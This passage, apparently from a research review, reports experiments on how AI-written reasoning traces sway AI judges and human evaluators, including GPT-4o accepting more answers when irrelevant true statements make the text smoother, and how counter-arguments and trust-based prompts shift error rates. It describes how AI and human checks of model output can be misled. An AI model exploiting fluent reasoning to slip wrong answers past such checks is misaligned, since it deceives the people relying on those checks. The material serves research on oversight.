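| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The trace misled the weaker judges. Qwen3-8B accepted half of the wrong answers without it and nearly all of them with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the trace to catch most of the errors it had missed, but it also began to reject almost half of the right answers. A judge that grades the reasoning instead of the answer will reject right answers that follow from faulty reasoning.

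Claude's overall accuracy as a judge still rose with the trace, from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers were wrong. If the model had been right 90% of the time and Claude's error rates had stayed the same, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from about 89% to 60%. But those error rates change with the task. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, Claude rejected 34% of the right answers without the trace and 30% with it.

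Stronger judges were not immune either. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more answers after seeing it.

Tu and colleagues then tested how much the smoothness of the text mattered by adding four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun, while keeping the answers the same. Of those answers, 44.8% were right. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of them without the added statements, 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, and 39.2% when they came at the end. GPT-4o was therefore responding partly to how well the text held together, which need not have anything to do with whether the answer is right.

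All the judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first. A judge that worked out its own answer beforehand might rely less on the trace.

### Counter-arguments and other remedies

In the exam study, showing people arguments for and against an answer led to the lowest misjudgment rate, 46.9%. People accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than with the full trace, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often, so their overall accuracy was the same. The arguments against an answer seem to have made people more sceptical, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the trace.

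An example from the study suggests why. R1 had correctly calculated an integral, but DeepSeek-V3 had to argue that the answer might be wrong. It listed possible mistakes, such as misusing a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, without finding any that R1 had made. A reader who can't do the calculation can't easily tell these hypothetical mistakes from a real one.

Whether the extra scepticism is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. At 50% accuracy, replacing the trace with arguments for and against would lead people to accept about 3.6 fewer wrong answers per 100, but also about 3.7 fewer right ones. At 90% accuracy, they would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers and 6.6 fewer right ones. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for restaurant recommendations.

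Srinivasan and Thomason tried to reduce this drawback by showing counter-arguments only to people who were likely to trust the assistant too much. In their experiments, each participant worked through 30 medical cases or science questions. For each one, they made a choice, saw the assistant's recommendation, made a final choice and then learned the right answer. The assistant also gave reasons why its recommendation might be wrong when a participant's trust rose above 8 out of 10, and reasons in favour when trust fell below 5.

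In a test with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, the reasons came from the model's own chains of thought. It answered each question ten times, and the assistant took a supporting argument from a chain that agreed with the majority or a counter-argument from one that didn't. The results cover cases where the participant had first disagreed with the model:

| | No added arguments | Arguments chosen by trust level |
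|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final choices correct, high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Written reasoning can therefore improve people's decisions when it supplies the side of the argument they tend to neglect. But if all ten chains reach the same wrong answer, there is no counter-argument to show, and that is also when the model looks most certain.

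Showing counter-arguments every time was less effective. When the simulated assistant was overconfident, trusting participants who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. Making trusting participants wait ten seconds before their final choice also reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not improve decisions.

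Checking for specific faults involves the same trade-off as counter-arguments. In Park and colleagues' tests of AI checkers, a prompt that described the types of error caught 79% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of intact chains of reasoning. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the intact chains.

Using trust to decide when to intervene is also difficult in practice. Participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments rated their trust after every question, which few users of an ordinary assistant would do. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from each person's interaction history, but none of their five methods could reliably identify when it was too high or too low.
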